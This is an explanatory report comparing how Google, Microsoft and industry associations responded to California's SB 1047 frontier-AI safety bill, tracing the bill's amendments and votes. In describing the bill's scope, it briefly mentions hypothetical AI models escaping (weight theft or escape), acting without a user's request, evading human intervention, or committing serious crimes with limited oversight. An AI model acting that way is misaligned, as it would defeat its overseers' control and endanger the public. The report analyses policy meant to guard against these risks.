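# How Google and Microsoft Responded to California's SB 1047, Compared with Their Positions in 2023 and 2025

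## What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047, California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required companies that train the most powerful AI models to guard against mass-casualty attacks and comparable disasters. Both houses of the legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Google opposed the bill, while Microsoft told reporters that it had taken no position and preferred federal law. By 2025, opponents of AI rules in the United States relied heavily on the argument that the country had to win a race with China. Did people who objected to the bill in 2024 already make that argument, and did they still accept that the danger was real?

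### Which models and which harms

SB 1047 would have regulated AI models themselves and the companies that build them, while most American AI bills that year dealt with the use and output of AI tools. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* draws this contrast with some 600 other bills in state legislatures. Google and Meta objected to the bill's focus on models and their developers. ABC News' *California considers unique safety regulations for AI companies* reports that they wanted rules for people who exploit AI systems to do harm, not for developers.

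SB 1047's title refers to "frontier" models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time and usually among the most expensive to train. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The bill's duties would have applied to "covered models", those whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and used computing that cost more than $100 million. The developer would have had to make a reasonable estimate of that cost, using average cloud prices when training began.

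The bill defined a large computing cluster as one with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, the smallest such cluster would need about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26 operations; real training runs fall short of theoretical speed and would take longer. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, 10^26 operations would cost exactly $100 million. Below that price, a developer could pass 10^26 operations, spend less than $100 million and stay outside the bill, so cheaper computing would have raised the amount of computing a model could use before the bill covered it. ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models* reported in August 2024 that no model had yet reached the $100 million mark. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), in its June analysis, described the bill's targets as models "so advanced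 that they are not yet known to exist". From 2027 a state agency would have updated the computing figure every year, but the dollar figure could have changed only with inflation or by a new act of the legislature.

The other way to come under the bill was fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on additional data. Fine-tuning can change what a model does or remove its safeguards, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, counted as the developer of a new covered model and had the full set of duties. A company that spent less had no duties as a developer. This mattered most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The letters of 2024 usually call these models "open source". The original developer's duties also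 covered certain "derivatives" of its model, including unmodified copies and copies combined with other software.

What the developer had to guard against was "critical harm", which came in four kinds:

- mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
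- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

In every case, the model had to have caused or "materially enabled" the harm. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It also excluded harm done by a model combined with other software, if the model had not materially contributed to that software's ability to cause the harm.

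Catastrophic risk, a phrase used throughout the debate, means the possibility that AI causes or enables harm on this scale. It includes human extinction but is much broader. The bill does not mention extinction, but the Assembly committee began its analysis with an open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies mentioned it.

### The developer's duties, in order

The bill would have imposed several duties on a developer before training began. The developer would have had to protect the model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification, including by sophisticated and well-resourced attackers. It would also have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", meaning a halt to the training run and to every copy of the model under its control. The definition did not cover copies that other people had downloaded and ran themselves. Before a shutdown, the developer would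 have had to consider whether it would disrupt critical infrastructure.

The central document was the safety and security protocol, which the developer would have had to write and implement before training. The protocol would have had to describe the company's protections, a procedure for testing whether the model, or an altered version of it, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the conditions under which the company would shut the model down. It also had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. Senior staff would have been responsible for compliance. The company would have had to review the protocol every year and publish it, with redactions only to protect public safety, trade secrets and legally confidential information. The Attorney General could have demanded the full version.

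Before releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, the developer would also have had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and keep records of the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. The developer would have had to take reasonable care to install safeguards and to make sure that investigators could trace the model's actions back to it. The developer could not have released a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would have decided for itself whether a model met this standard, without applying for a licence, and the state could have challenged the decision in court.

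Within 30 days of releasing a model, and every year afterwards, a company would have had to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The statement had to include an assessment of the risk that the company's protocol might not be enough. From 1 January 2026, an independent auditor would have had to examine compliance each year, and the company would have had to publish a redacted report. The company would also have had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. An incident could be the theft or escape of the model's weights, a critical failure of controls, unauthorised use to cause critical harm, or the model acting without a user's request, provided that the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

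SB 1047 would have protected whistleblowers among a developer's employees, contractors and unpaid advisers on critical risks. They could have gone to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner if they had reasonable cause to believe that the developer was breaking its safety duties, or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm even if the company had broken no law. The bill would have barred developers from silencing or retaliating against them, and required an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates to the person who made the report.

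The bill would also have applied to Google and Microsoft because they rent out computing power on a vast scale. The operator of a large cluster would have had to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model, assess whether the customer intended to train one, keep records for seven years, and be able to shut off the computing power that customer was using.

### Enforcement, liability and federal law

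The Attorney General would have enforced the bill and could have sued for civil penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model just over the threshold, the maximums would have been about $10 million and $30 million. These penalties would have applied only if a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or had created an imminent threat to public safety. The Attorney General could also have sought damages and court orders under separate provisions that did not state that condition.

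Developer liability is a company's legal responsibility for harm done with a model it trained, including harm done by other people. Under SB 1047, much of this liability would have depended on whether the developer took reasonable care, meaning the precautions a prudent person would take. To decide this, a court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks. No factor would have been decisive alone. The Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis of the bill (2024) noted that existing California law already held people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. The bill would have left such laws in place and voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability to its customers.

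SB 1047's requirements would not have applied to the extent that federal law preempted, or overrode, them. Congress could therefore have displaced all or part of the bill by legislating. A separate clause exempted products and services where the requirements strictly conflicted with a developer's contract with the federal government.

### From spring draft to final text

The bill went through twelve versions, from the introduced text to the enrolled one, so arguments made in April do not always apply to the August text. Under the March draft, a developer would assess before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had, or came close to having, a "hazardous capability". A hazardous capability was one that made critical harms significantly easier to cause. A developer that could make the determination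 would certify it under penalty of perjury and avoid most of the other duties. Later spring drafts, one of which the legislative database LegiPlex reproduces, renamed this the limited duty exemption.

The Assembly privacy committee removed the exemption in June, so every covered model was subject to all the duties. The largest round of concessions to critics came on 15 August. Nathan Calvin described them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. According to MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes*, the amendments focused liability on events that had already happened.

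| | Spring (March and April) | June | August (final) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited duty exemption | Open to a developer that could reasonably exclude a hazardous capability | Removed | Absent |
| Frontier Model Division | A new office in the Department of Technology | Under a new five-member board in the Government Operations Agency | Removed; main tasks go to the agency, with a nine-member board to approve its rules |
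| Perjury | Applies to false certifications | Still applies | Removed |
| Standard for the developer | "Reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability, to gain the exemption | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Threshold for covered models | 10^26 operations or similar performance; no dollar figure in March | 10^26 operations and $100 million; fine-tuning from 3×10^25 operations | As in June, plus a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning |

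Under the June draft, the protocol had to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk. The final text instead required reasonable care, the usual test in accident law, which depends on what the developer did. Calvin's reason for the change was that models can behave in unexpected ways and nobody can foresee every harm. Some of the later changes made the bill stricter. The June draft had delayed compulsory outside audits until 2028, but the final text required them from 2026. The August amendments also required companies to publish protocols that they would previously have sent only to the state.

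### Dates and votes

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. According to FastDemocracy's record of the later steps, three Senate committees approved it without a vote against, and the full Senate passed it 32–1 on 21 May. Opposition grew in the Assembly, where the committee votes went from 8–0 in June to 9–1 in July and 11–3 on 15 August. The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on 28 August. The next day the Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments 30–9, with eight more votes against than in May, even though the August changes had made the bill less strict.

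The Assembly vote was 48–16 in the final record. Same-day counts differed. Ghaffary (2024) reported 41–9 for Bloomberg, and *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, gave 49–15.

The bill reached Governor Newsom on 9 September 2024. He vetoed it on 29 September, objecting chiefly that it singled out models by size and cost regardless of how people used them (Newsom, 2024, *SB 1047 Veto Message*).

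### California's industry and America's lead

Critics who warn that a bill like SB 1047 will lead to the loss of the lead in AI can mean two different things. The location argument is that a rule will drive AI work out of California, where Newsom counted 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Under the competitiveness framing, critics judge AI rules first by their effect on the United States' lead over rival countries, above all China. A laboratory's move from San Francisco to Austin would be a loss for California but not for the country.

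The two arguments also point to different remedies. A single federal law would answer the location argument, because a company could not avoid it by moving to another state. It would not address concerns about China, because American developers would still bear costs that Chinese developers would not. The arguments overlap when a critic warns that companies will leave the country. They are also hard to tell apart when a critic says only that a bill will harm "innovation", which fits either argument. The most reliable way to distinguish them is to check whether the critic names another state or another country as the rival.

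In this report, a concession of risk is a statement, made while opposing a rule, that catastrophic harm from AI is possible or that some safety rule is needed. Saying that some rule is needed is much easier, because a company can call for sensible safety rules without taking a view on engineered pandemics or attacks on the power grid.

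## What Google and Microsoft said in their own names

### Google's letter to lawmakers

In a letter to California lawmakers, Google claimed that SB 1047 would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, a CalMatters story from the days before the Appropriations Committee's vote of 15 August 2024, quotes only that clause from the letter. Later that month, Bensinger's Reuters story *Big Tech wants AI to be regulated* reported that Google had expressed concerns in a letter to Senator Wiener, probably the same letter. Neither story gives the letter's date or signatory.

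The Assembly amended SB 1047 on 3 July, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024), and Wiener's next changes, which included his largest concessions, came with the vote of 15 August. Given its timing, Google's letter concerned the July text or an earlier one. The concessions do not seem to have won Google over. In September the San Francisco Standard still counted Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, among the companies opposing the bill, as quoted in Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill*.

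In the clause that CalMatters printed, Google's complaint is about California's appeal to AI companies. "The world's" makes the comparison wider than Texas or Washington, but Google named no other state or country as a rival and did not mention China. On this evidence, Google was making the location argument, with no sign of the competitiveness framing.

The clause also contains no acknowledgment of risk. Google came closest to one in its preference, reported by ABC News, for rules on people who exploit AI systems to do harm. That preference implies that people can misuse AI, though the misuse could be fraud as easily as a biological weapon. It is also the closest thing to a counter-proposal in the press accounts of Google's position. Bensinger noted that technology companies had themselves warned of software that might evade human intervention and cause cyberattacks, but he attributed the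 warning to the industry in general, not to Google's letter.

Lovely (2024) pointed out in the Nation article *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* that SB 1047 applied to anybody doing business in the state. If so, a company that moved its researchers to Texas but kept selling its model to Californians would have had the same duties as before. The bill gave developers more reason to withhold a model from California than to move the people who built it. Google's phrase covers both development and deployment, and the argument about California is considerably stronger for deployment.

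Google's ranking of California could also have been accurate even if SB 1047 did not impose a heavy burden. Lovely described the European Union's AI Act as the only significant set of binding Western rules on general-purpose AI, and those rules had yet to take effect. Almost any binding law on frontier models would therefore have put California among the strictest jurisdictions in the West.

Wiener answered that the industry had made this prediction before. In July, he told an audience at Y Combinator, an organisation that funds and trains startups, that people in technology had said "everyone was going to leave California" over the state's 2018 privacy law, and it had not happened. The precedent is only moderately helpful, since SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing some models altogether, which is much more drastic than regulating how companies handle personal data. Governor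 Newsom took the worry seriously, warning at an AI symposium in May that overregulation could put California in "a perilous position", though he added that the state also had "an obligation to lead".

Reporters often named Google and Meta together, which makes it easy to credit one with the other's arguments. Bensinger, in Reuters, attributes to Meta the claim that the bill threatened to make the state unfavourable to AI development and deployment, and CalMatters quotes almost the same words from Google. Both companies may have written something similar, or one of the stories may name the wrong company. CalMatters' direct quotation is better evidence than Reuters' paraphrase.

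Meta's best-documented objection was that the bill would discourage companies from releasing open-weight models such as its own Llama. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, made this argument in a June letter to Wiener. Google had also released open models and tools, including the language model BERT in 2018 and the machine-learning toolkit TensorFlow. But The Markup attributes the open-source objection to Meta and other critics, and reports no such argument from Google.

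### Microsoft's letter and its neutrality

Microsoft's position is harder to establish because the news stories conflict. In a passage on how vocally the technology giants had opposed SB 1047, The Markup mentions "lengthy letters" that Meta, Microsoft and Google sent to lawmakers, but it quotes nothing from Microsoft's. KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct* lists Microsoft, Google, Meta and OpenAI among industry opponents who lobbied on AI legislation. That sentence compares Wiener's bill with one by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan on discriminatory AI, so it is unclear which company opposed which bill. According to Wikipedia's article on SB 1047, Microsoft proposed substantial amendments, but neither news story confirms this.

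A Microsoft lobbyist told Lovely that the company was officially neutral and preferred a national law. Lovely's article appeared on 15 August and describes the bill as it stood before that day's amendments. Some days later, when the amended bill was awaiting a vote in the full Assembly, Robyn Hines, Microsoft's senior director of state government affairs, answered questions for KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*. She wrote that Microsoft had taken no position and would prefer federal legislation, but "will continue to work with Senator Wiener and others" on a law. Both accounts come from the company and they agree, so they are the best evidence of its formal position. They also suggest that the August amendments did not change that position.

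A company could ask California lawmakers to change SB 1047 without taking a formal position on the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), its analysis for the 18 June hearing, ends with a register of organisations under four headings: support, support if amended, opposition, and oppose unless amended. It has no heading for organisations that want changes but have not decided whether they want the bill, so such an organisation could send pages of criticism without appearing in the register.

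The June register lists twenty-one organisations as opponents of one kind or the other, including the Flasher Barricade Association. Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic are not in it. A company's absence doesn't show that it stayed neutral later in the summer, because Google and Meta were also absent and did not stay neutral.

Organisations also offer support or drop opposition in return for amendments. The Assembly Judiciary Committee heard SB 1047 on 2 July, and CalMatters' transcript of that hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), includes an example from a different bill, on oversight of the Bay Area's BART rail system. A transit workers' union withdrew its opposition because the committee was amending the bill, and BART had made its support conditional on amendments. The committee's rules gave each side two main witnesses, with about two minutes each, and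 allowed other speakers to give only their name, organisation and position. A company with detailed criticisms therefore had to put them in writing.

Microsoft may have stayed neutral so that it could still offer its support, or threaten its opposition, in return for changes to the bill. Hines's promise to keep working with Wiener is consistent with that. GitHub, the software-sharing site that Microsoft owns, hosted a town hall with Wiener at which defenders of open-source software criticised the bill, but hosting it did not commit Microsoft to their view.

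Microsoft's preference for federal law was compatible with either supporting or opposing SB 1047. OpenAI had the same preference and opposed the bill. According to Lovely, OpenAI told Wiener that serious AI risks were national security matters for the federal government to regulate. But Wiener also said that he would prefer "one strong federal law", and he wrote a state bill because he did not expect Congress to act. Microsoft could consistently hold that Congress should legislate, ask for changes to the bill in case California legislated first, and decline to say whether it should pass.

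The five large developers whose positions reporters followed most closely did not act as a bloc.

| Company | Before the August amendments | After them |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Opposed, with a letter to lawmakers | Still among the opponents in September |
| Meta | Opposed, with a letter to Wiener in June | Still among the opponents in September |
| OpenAI | At first no public position | Opposed; wanted federal regulation |
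| Anthropic | Offered support if Wiener made extensive changes | Welcomed the changes but kept some doubts |
| Microsoft | Officially neutral; preferred a national law | No position; preferred federal law |

OpenAI's row shows that "no position" can be temporary. Hines was describing Microsoft's position in the second half of August, so her statement is not evidence of what the company told Newsom's office in September, if it told the office anything.

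### What neutrality leaves open

A company may work against a bill without taking a public position on it. The Markup's *Google Wasn't Against This Privacy Bill Officially* (2025) reports that Google did not publicly share its position on AB 566, a 2025 California privacy bill, but paid groups such as the California Chamber of Commerce to influence legislators on its behalf. Google registered to lobby on 17 state bills that year and publicly stated its position on only one, about online age verification.

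This evidence is about Google in a different year, so it doesn't show that Microsoft did the same with SB 1047. It does mean that we can call Microsoft neutral only in its public statements, because its private lobbying is unknown. If Google usually left the public argument to others, its decision to criticise SB 1047 under its own name in 2024 suggests that the bill worried it more than most. Lovely, who had no sympathy for the company's case, called the positions of Google and Meta "unusually strong".

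Microsoft's view of catastrophic risk is just as hard to infer from its neutrality. Hines wrote that the company wanted legislation to advance "sensible safety and security protections". This accepts that some safety rule was desirable, but KQED's quotation does not mention weapons, infrastructure or systems beyond human control. Her sentence is not strictly a concession about risk, because Microsoft was not opposing the bill when she wrote it.

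Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned from OpenAI earlier in 2024, supported the bill. He said he had witnessed a safety violation in 2022, when Microsoft deployed an OpenAI model early to a few thousand users in India without approval. He told CalMatters that SB 1047 would either have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly. That is doubtful, because ABC News reported that no model had reached the bill's $100 million threshold by August 2024. If that is right, the bill would not have covered a model from 2022, and OpenAI would have had no duties under it.

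Kokotajlo's broader point, that employees are well placed to notice dangerous conduct, does not depend on that example. In their letters, Google, Microsoft and Meta said little about the whistleblower provisions, The Markup found, and Google declined to comment on them. CalMatters found that opponents concentrated on the testing requirements and the other safety duties. The companies may have said little because they had no serious objection to protecting whistleblowers, or because they saw no advantage in arguing publicly against it.

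### The employees who backed the bill

In June, more than a dozen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google had already called for those protections in an open letter. They argued that existing whistleblower law mainly protected people who reported illegal conduct, while many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated. Shortly afterwards, the Assembly privacy committee recommended stronger whistleblower provisions. Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, said she had helped add them because people in the industry felt muzzled by non-disclosure agreements. Google staff therefore probably had some influence on the text of a bill that Google opposed.

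A larger group endorsed the whole bill on 9 September 2024, the day it reached Newsom. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported around 120 signatories, all current or former employees of AI companies, while Tech.co reported 113. They wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, both of which were among the bill's critical harms. They considered it "feasible and appropriate" for frontier companies to test for such dangers and adopt reasonable safeguards, and called the bill "a meaningful step forward".

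The San Francisco Standard counted 37 signatories who worked for companies that opposed SB 1047, including 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. About a third of the signatories were therefore publicly disagreeing with their current employer. The Standard counted only staff of opposing companies, so its figures don't show how many people at Microsoft supported the bill.

Many of the best-known signatories had already left the companies where they became prominent. Geoffrey Hinton, a winner of the Turing Award in computing, had worked at Google Brain, and Jan Leike had helped lead a safety team at OpenAI. Others still held senior posts elsewhere. Chris Olah was a co-founder of Anthropic, and Rob Keele was the head of legal at Elon Musk's xAI.

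The signatories chose themselves, so we can't infer from 19 names what most people at Google DeepMind thought. Support may well have been wider than the list, since some people signed anonymously and others may have kept quiet for fear of their employer. OpenAI had until recently made departing staff sign agreements not to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. A researcher at an unnamed leading company also told Lovely that colleagues working on safety there seemed "broadly supportive" of SB 1047, but this was one person's impression, and safety researchers are the employees most likely to favour a safety law.

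The employees and Google addressed different issues. The signatories argued that severe harm was possible and that companies could test for it, while Google's quoted objection was about California's appeal as a place to develop and deploy AI. A researcher at Google DeepMind could have agreed with both. The employees' statement counts more against the objection that the dangers were too speculative to justify a law, but the people who made that objection most openly were not speaking for Google.

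Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, told KQED that the bill regulated "hypothetical risks" rather than the risks of actual applications. Fei-Fei Li, a former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, also opposed the bill, warning that its shutdown requirement would devastate open-source development. Reporters often mentioned the Google careers of Ng, Li and Geoffrey Hinton, but all three had left the company by 2024, so neither Ng's dismissal of the danger nor Hinton's alarm about it represents Google's view.

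Google's business ties are also a poor guide to its position on the bill. Its parent company, Alphabet, had invested in Anthropic, but Google continued to oppose the bill after Wiener rewrote it in August using Anthropic's suggestions. Google and Anthropic also belonged to TechNet, a trade association that opposed SB 1047 while Anthropic was offering to support an amended version.

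## What the trade associations wrote as the bill changed

TechNet was one of eight associations that signed a joint letter against SB 1047 on 26 March 2024. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) led the coalition, and its policy advocate Ronak Daylami signed for the others. The coalition wrote again on 8 May, 23 August and 6 September, each time about an amended bill. It reused whole paragraphs, so it is easy to see which complaints it dropped, kept or added.

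In March, the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) wrote to the Senate Appropriations Committee in May. CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024) made a short appeal to legislators in August, before the last votes. In September, CalChamber (2024) and thirteen other groups asked Governor Newsom to veto the bill.

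| Objection | March | May | August | September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certifying a model before training it | A "catch-22" | Renamed, but no real change | Amendments "touched on" it | Absent |
| Perjury | Yes | Yes | Amendments "touched on" it | Amendments "touched on" it |
| A new state office, the Frontier Model Division | Yes | Yes, at greater length | Absent | Absent |
| Vague rules on reporting incidents | Yes | Yes | Absent | Absent |
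| Liability for other people's misuse; checks on cloud customers; size as a measure of risk; conflict with federal efforts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Foreign rivals | Dangerous models from beyond California | Adds US leadership in cloud computing | Other countries could "dominate" AI | As in August |

The coalition stopped objecting to the Frontier Model Division after Wiener removed it from the bill. It also stopped objecting to incident reporting, even though the final bill still gave developers only 72 hours to report. The coalition may have been satisfied with the narrower definition of an incident, which by then covered only events that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

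At least one of the objections the coalition kept was out of date. In August and September, it complained that cloud companies would have to predict whether a customer "intends to utilize the computing cluster to deploy a covered model". It attributed these words to the bill, but the Assembly privacy committee's June amendments had changed "deploy" to "train". Cloud companies such as Google and Microsoft would have had to check their customers under either wording, but the coalition seems to have reused the passage from March without comparing it with the new text.

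The coalition's budget argument also changed between letters. In May, it put the bill's cost to the state in the "tens of millions of dollars", then mentioned the new division and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster. It treated lost tax revenue as a further, larger concern. By September, the bill no longer included the division, and the coalition gave the same figure for lost tax revenue alone. It cited no source for the figure in either letter.

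### Certifying a model that did not yet exist

The March draft required developers to assess, before training a model, whether they could rule out hazardous capabilities. The coalition replied that developers have to train a model to test it. It argued that requiring the assessment first would put them in a "perpetual catch-22" and stop them from training frontier models altogether.

Other associations made the same complaint. Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology industry group, wrote on 11 March that developers would have to judge a model "before the capabilities of a model are even truly knowable". BSA (2024), which represents business software companies, wrote on 1 April that the bill ruled out "the exact type of activity a developer would use to assess the risks".

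They were right that nobody can test a model that does not exist, but the March draft did not make the determination a condition of training. A developer that could not make it could still train the model, subject to the bill's other duties. In its May letter, the coalition itself described requirements for "a developer who could not make a positive safety determination". Those requirements would have had little point if that developer could not train at all. One of the other duties did restrict training. Developers had to refrain from training while an unreasonable risk remained, as BSA (2024) noted in a second letter on 11 June. That restriction was much narrower than a ban on all frontier training.

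Wiener's spring amendments turned the determination into an optional "limited duty exemption". The coalition called this "a distinction without a difference" in May and left out the catch-22 paragraph, but the paragraph was back in the letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted in June.

The committee agreed with CalChamber that it was confusing to ask developers to assess a model "before it exists", and quoted the group at length to explain the problem. It then removed the exemption, which had offered developers a way out of the other duties, rather than keeping it and moving the test to after training. It did so partly because it saw little sense in excusing some of the largest models from a bill about large models.

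In March, the coalition had described the timing problem as enough to prevent frontier training altogether, but in August it acknowledged the timing change with just four words in a parenthesis, "the timing of training". In September, its only example of what the amendments had improved was perjury, and it described such improvements as "at the edges of the bill".

One explanation is that the coalition would have opposed any version of the bill. It wrote in August that no amendment could fix a bill that was "broken at its core", which gave Wiener little reason to make further concessions. A more charitable explanation is that the coalition had several independent objections and the most important, developer liability, still applied. The coalition had also been more generous in its June letter, where it credited recent amendments with "important steps in responding to the open-source community".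 BSA went further that month and asked lawmakers to keep the new definition of a full shutdown because it took account of open-source development.

### From other states to other countries

The places the coalition presented as California's rivals changed between March and May. In March it warned that the bill would encourage developers "to move into other states". It also warned that the bill could keep Californian companies from developing defences against dangerous models from "territories beyond California's control". In May it added that customer checks inconsistent with federal rules could harm US leadership in cloud computing, and that investment would go to technology hubs "both inside and outside the U.S."

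In August, the coalition added an argument about competitiveness. It said California was home to the leading AI companies, then wrote that weakening "our competitive advantage" would open "the door for other countries to dominate the future of AI". It kept the passage in September and did not name China in any of the four texts.

The passage leaves out a step. For other countries to benefit, companies would have to go abroad rather than to Texas, or the bill would have to slow them down wherever they were. The coalition's one specific claim about foreign competition was that customers would leave "US-based cloud providers" to avoid identity checks and shutdown powers, but it did not estimate how many would leave.

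The coalition's view of the danger is less clear. In March it wrote of "the very real risks posed by small but malicious models" to argue against the bill's size threshold. In September it told Newsom that the threats "in no way appear to be imminent", while agreeing that regulatory efforts on AI safety were "critical". The March and September statements are compatible if small models were the more dangerous ones, but the coalition gave no evidence for that. It also conceded that some rule was needed but argued for delay, saying it would support an executive order or a bill the following year, perhaps based on federal safety standards.

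The coalition also added two points about liability. It compared model developers to engine makers who had to guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car, and it asked whether releasing a model could ever count as "reasonable care" if the developer could not completely rule out later misuse. Wiener had adopted the reasonable care standard on 15 August as a concession to critics, and the coalition cited it as an example of vagueness eight days later.

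### The associations that wrote separately

Chamber of Progress came closest to denying the danger. It wrote that the bill made developers engage in "speculative fiction" about nightmare scenarios with "no basis in reality", although it supported regulation of specific harms. It praised California's technology economy and noted that the state had 35 of the world's top 50 AI companies, but it did not predict that any would leave, nor did it appeal to national security. Its main economic objection was that the bill would entrench the largest developers by favouring existing models, and models built on them, over new ones. It also praised CalCompute.

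The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote to Newsom on 22 August, six days before the Assembly vote. It accepted an "important and appropriate role for government regulation of AI to mitigate potential risks", without specifying the risks. It called SB 1047 "premature", said it duplicated federal work, and worried most about small businesses and startups that relied on open-source models. It feared the bill would "stifle positive U.S. advancements". The letter appealed to American progress without mentioning foreign rivals, and it did not predict that companies would leave California.

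In a joint veto request on 30 August, SIIA (2024) and the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) made the strongest appeal to security. They told Newsom that the bill would "weaken U.S. national security", most concretely by directing users to "less safe foreign models". But if the bill applied to anyone doing business in California, as Lovely reported, a foreign company that sold a covered model there would have had the same duties as an American one. The warning is more plausible for foreign open-weight models that Californians could download from a developer outside the state's jurisdiction.

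SIIA and CTA also argued that the bill would "inevitably" make innovators consider doing business elsewhere. If it did not, they wrote, American innovators would "struggle to maintain their edge internationally" because of uncertain liability. They called AI safety "a critical issue for policymakers at all levels of government", but argued that the science of measuring it was too immature to support legal liability.

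The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA) used similar language in August. Its *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) said the bill would harm California's economy and "undermine America's global leadership in AI". NVCA counted more than 4,200 Californian AI startups that had raised $159 billion since 2020. It then joined the coalition's September letter. SIIA and the state manufacturers' association, which had both signed the March and May letters, did not. SIIA had already asked for a veto separately, so its absence doesn't suggest that it had changed its position.

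Some appeals to leadership were about California's position rather than foreign rivals. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, wrote that SB 1047 risked undermining "the competitiveness and creativity that fuel California's leadership". TechNet was already appealing to national leadership before the bill. Its 2021 description of itself, reproduced in Tech Oversight's *Big Tech opposition to KOSA* (2024), included a commitment to making the United States "the world leader in innovation", so the letter about American leadership that it signed in 2024 partly repeated its usual pitch.

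### Which associations the two companies belonged to

Google had ties to most of the bill's organised opponents. Its 2025 list, *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations*, includes CalChamber, TechNet, CCIA, SIIA, CTA, Chamber of Progress and the U.S. Chamber. The list covers groups that receive Google's largest policy contributions, including some universities and charities, so an entry does not always mean formal membership. It also dates from a year after SB 1047, though there is earlier evidence for some associations. Tech Oversight cites a 2022 TechNet membership page that included Google, and Google's *2023 Environmental Report* (2023) confirms that the company belonged to the U.S. Chamber.

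The best source on Microsoft's memberships is its *Trade Association (501c6) Memberships FY24*, which covers the fiscal year that ended in June 2024. It lists a payment of between $500,000 and $999,999 to the U.S. Chamber, and none to CalChamber, TechNet, CCIA, SIIA, CTA or Chamber of Progress. The list is incomplete, however, since it also omits BSA, which named Microsoft as a member in its April and June letters. The lowest payment band starts at $25,000, so smaller memberships may be missing.

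| Association | Position on SB 1047 | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalChamber | Opposed; led the coalition | On 2025 list; member in a 2024 press account | On FY21 list, not on FY24 list; member in a 2024 press account |
| TechNet | Opposed; in the coalition | Member in 2022; on 2025 list | Not on FY24 list |
| CCIA | Opposed; in the coalition | On 2025 list | Not on FY24 list |
| SIIA | Opposed; in the coalition until August, then wrote with CTA | On 2025 list | Not on FY24 list |
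| CTA | Opposed | On 2025 list | Not on FY24 list |
| Chamber of Progress | Opposed | On 2025 list | Not on FY24 list |
| U.S. Chamber | Opposed | Member in 2023; on 2025 list | Member |
| BSA | Oppose unless amended (June) | Not among BSA's members | Member |

Microsoft's link to CalChamber is the most doubtful entry. Microsoft's *Trade Association (501c6) Memberships FY21* lists CalChamber in the $25,000 to $99,000 band. Sustainable Views' *US companies remain with associations despite divergence on climate* (November 2024) still describes both Microsoft and Google as members. Microsoft may have paid less by then, or the journalist may have relied on older information.

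### How far a letter represents a member

*Transparency*, Google's page on political engagement, says that supporting an organisation does not mean endorsing its "entire agenda, its events or advocacy positions". Microsoft's policy is not to support groups that spend "an abundance of their resources" working against its business interests and policy agenda. By that standard, a member should broadly agree with its association's work but can disagree about a particular bill.

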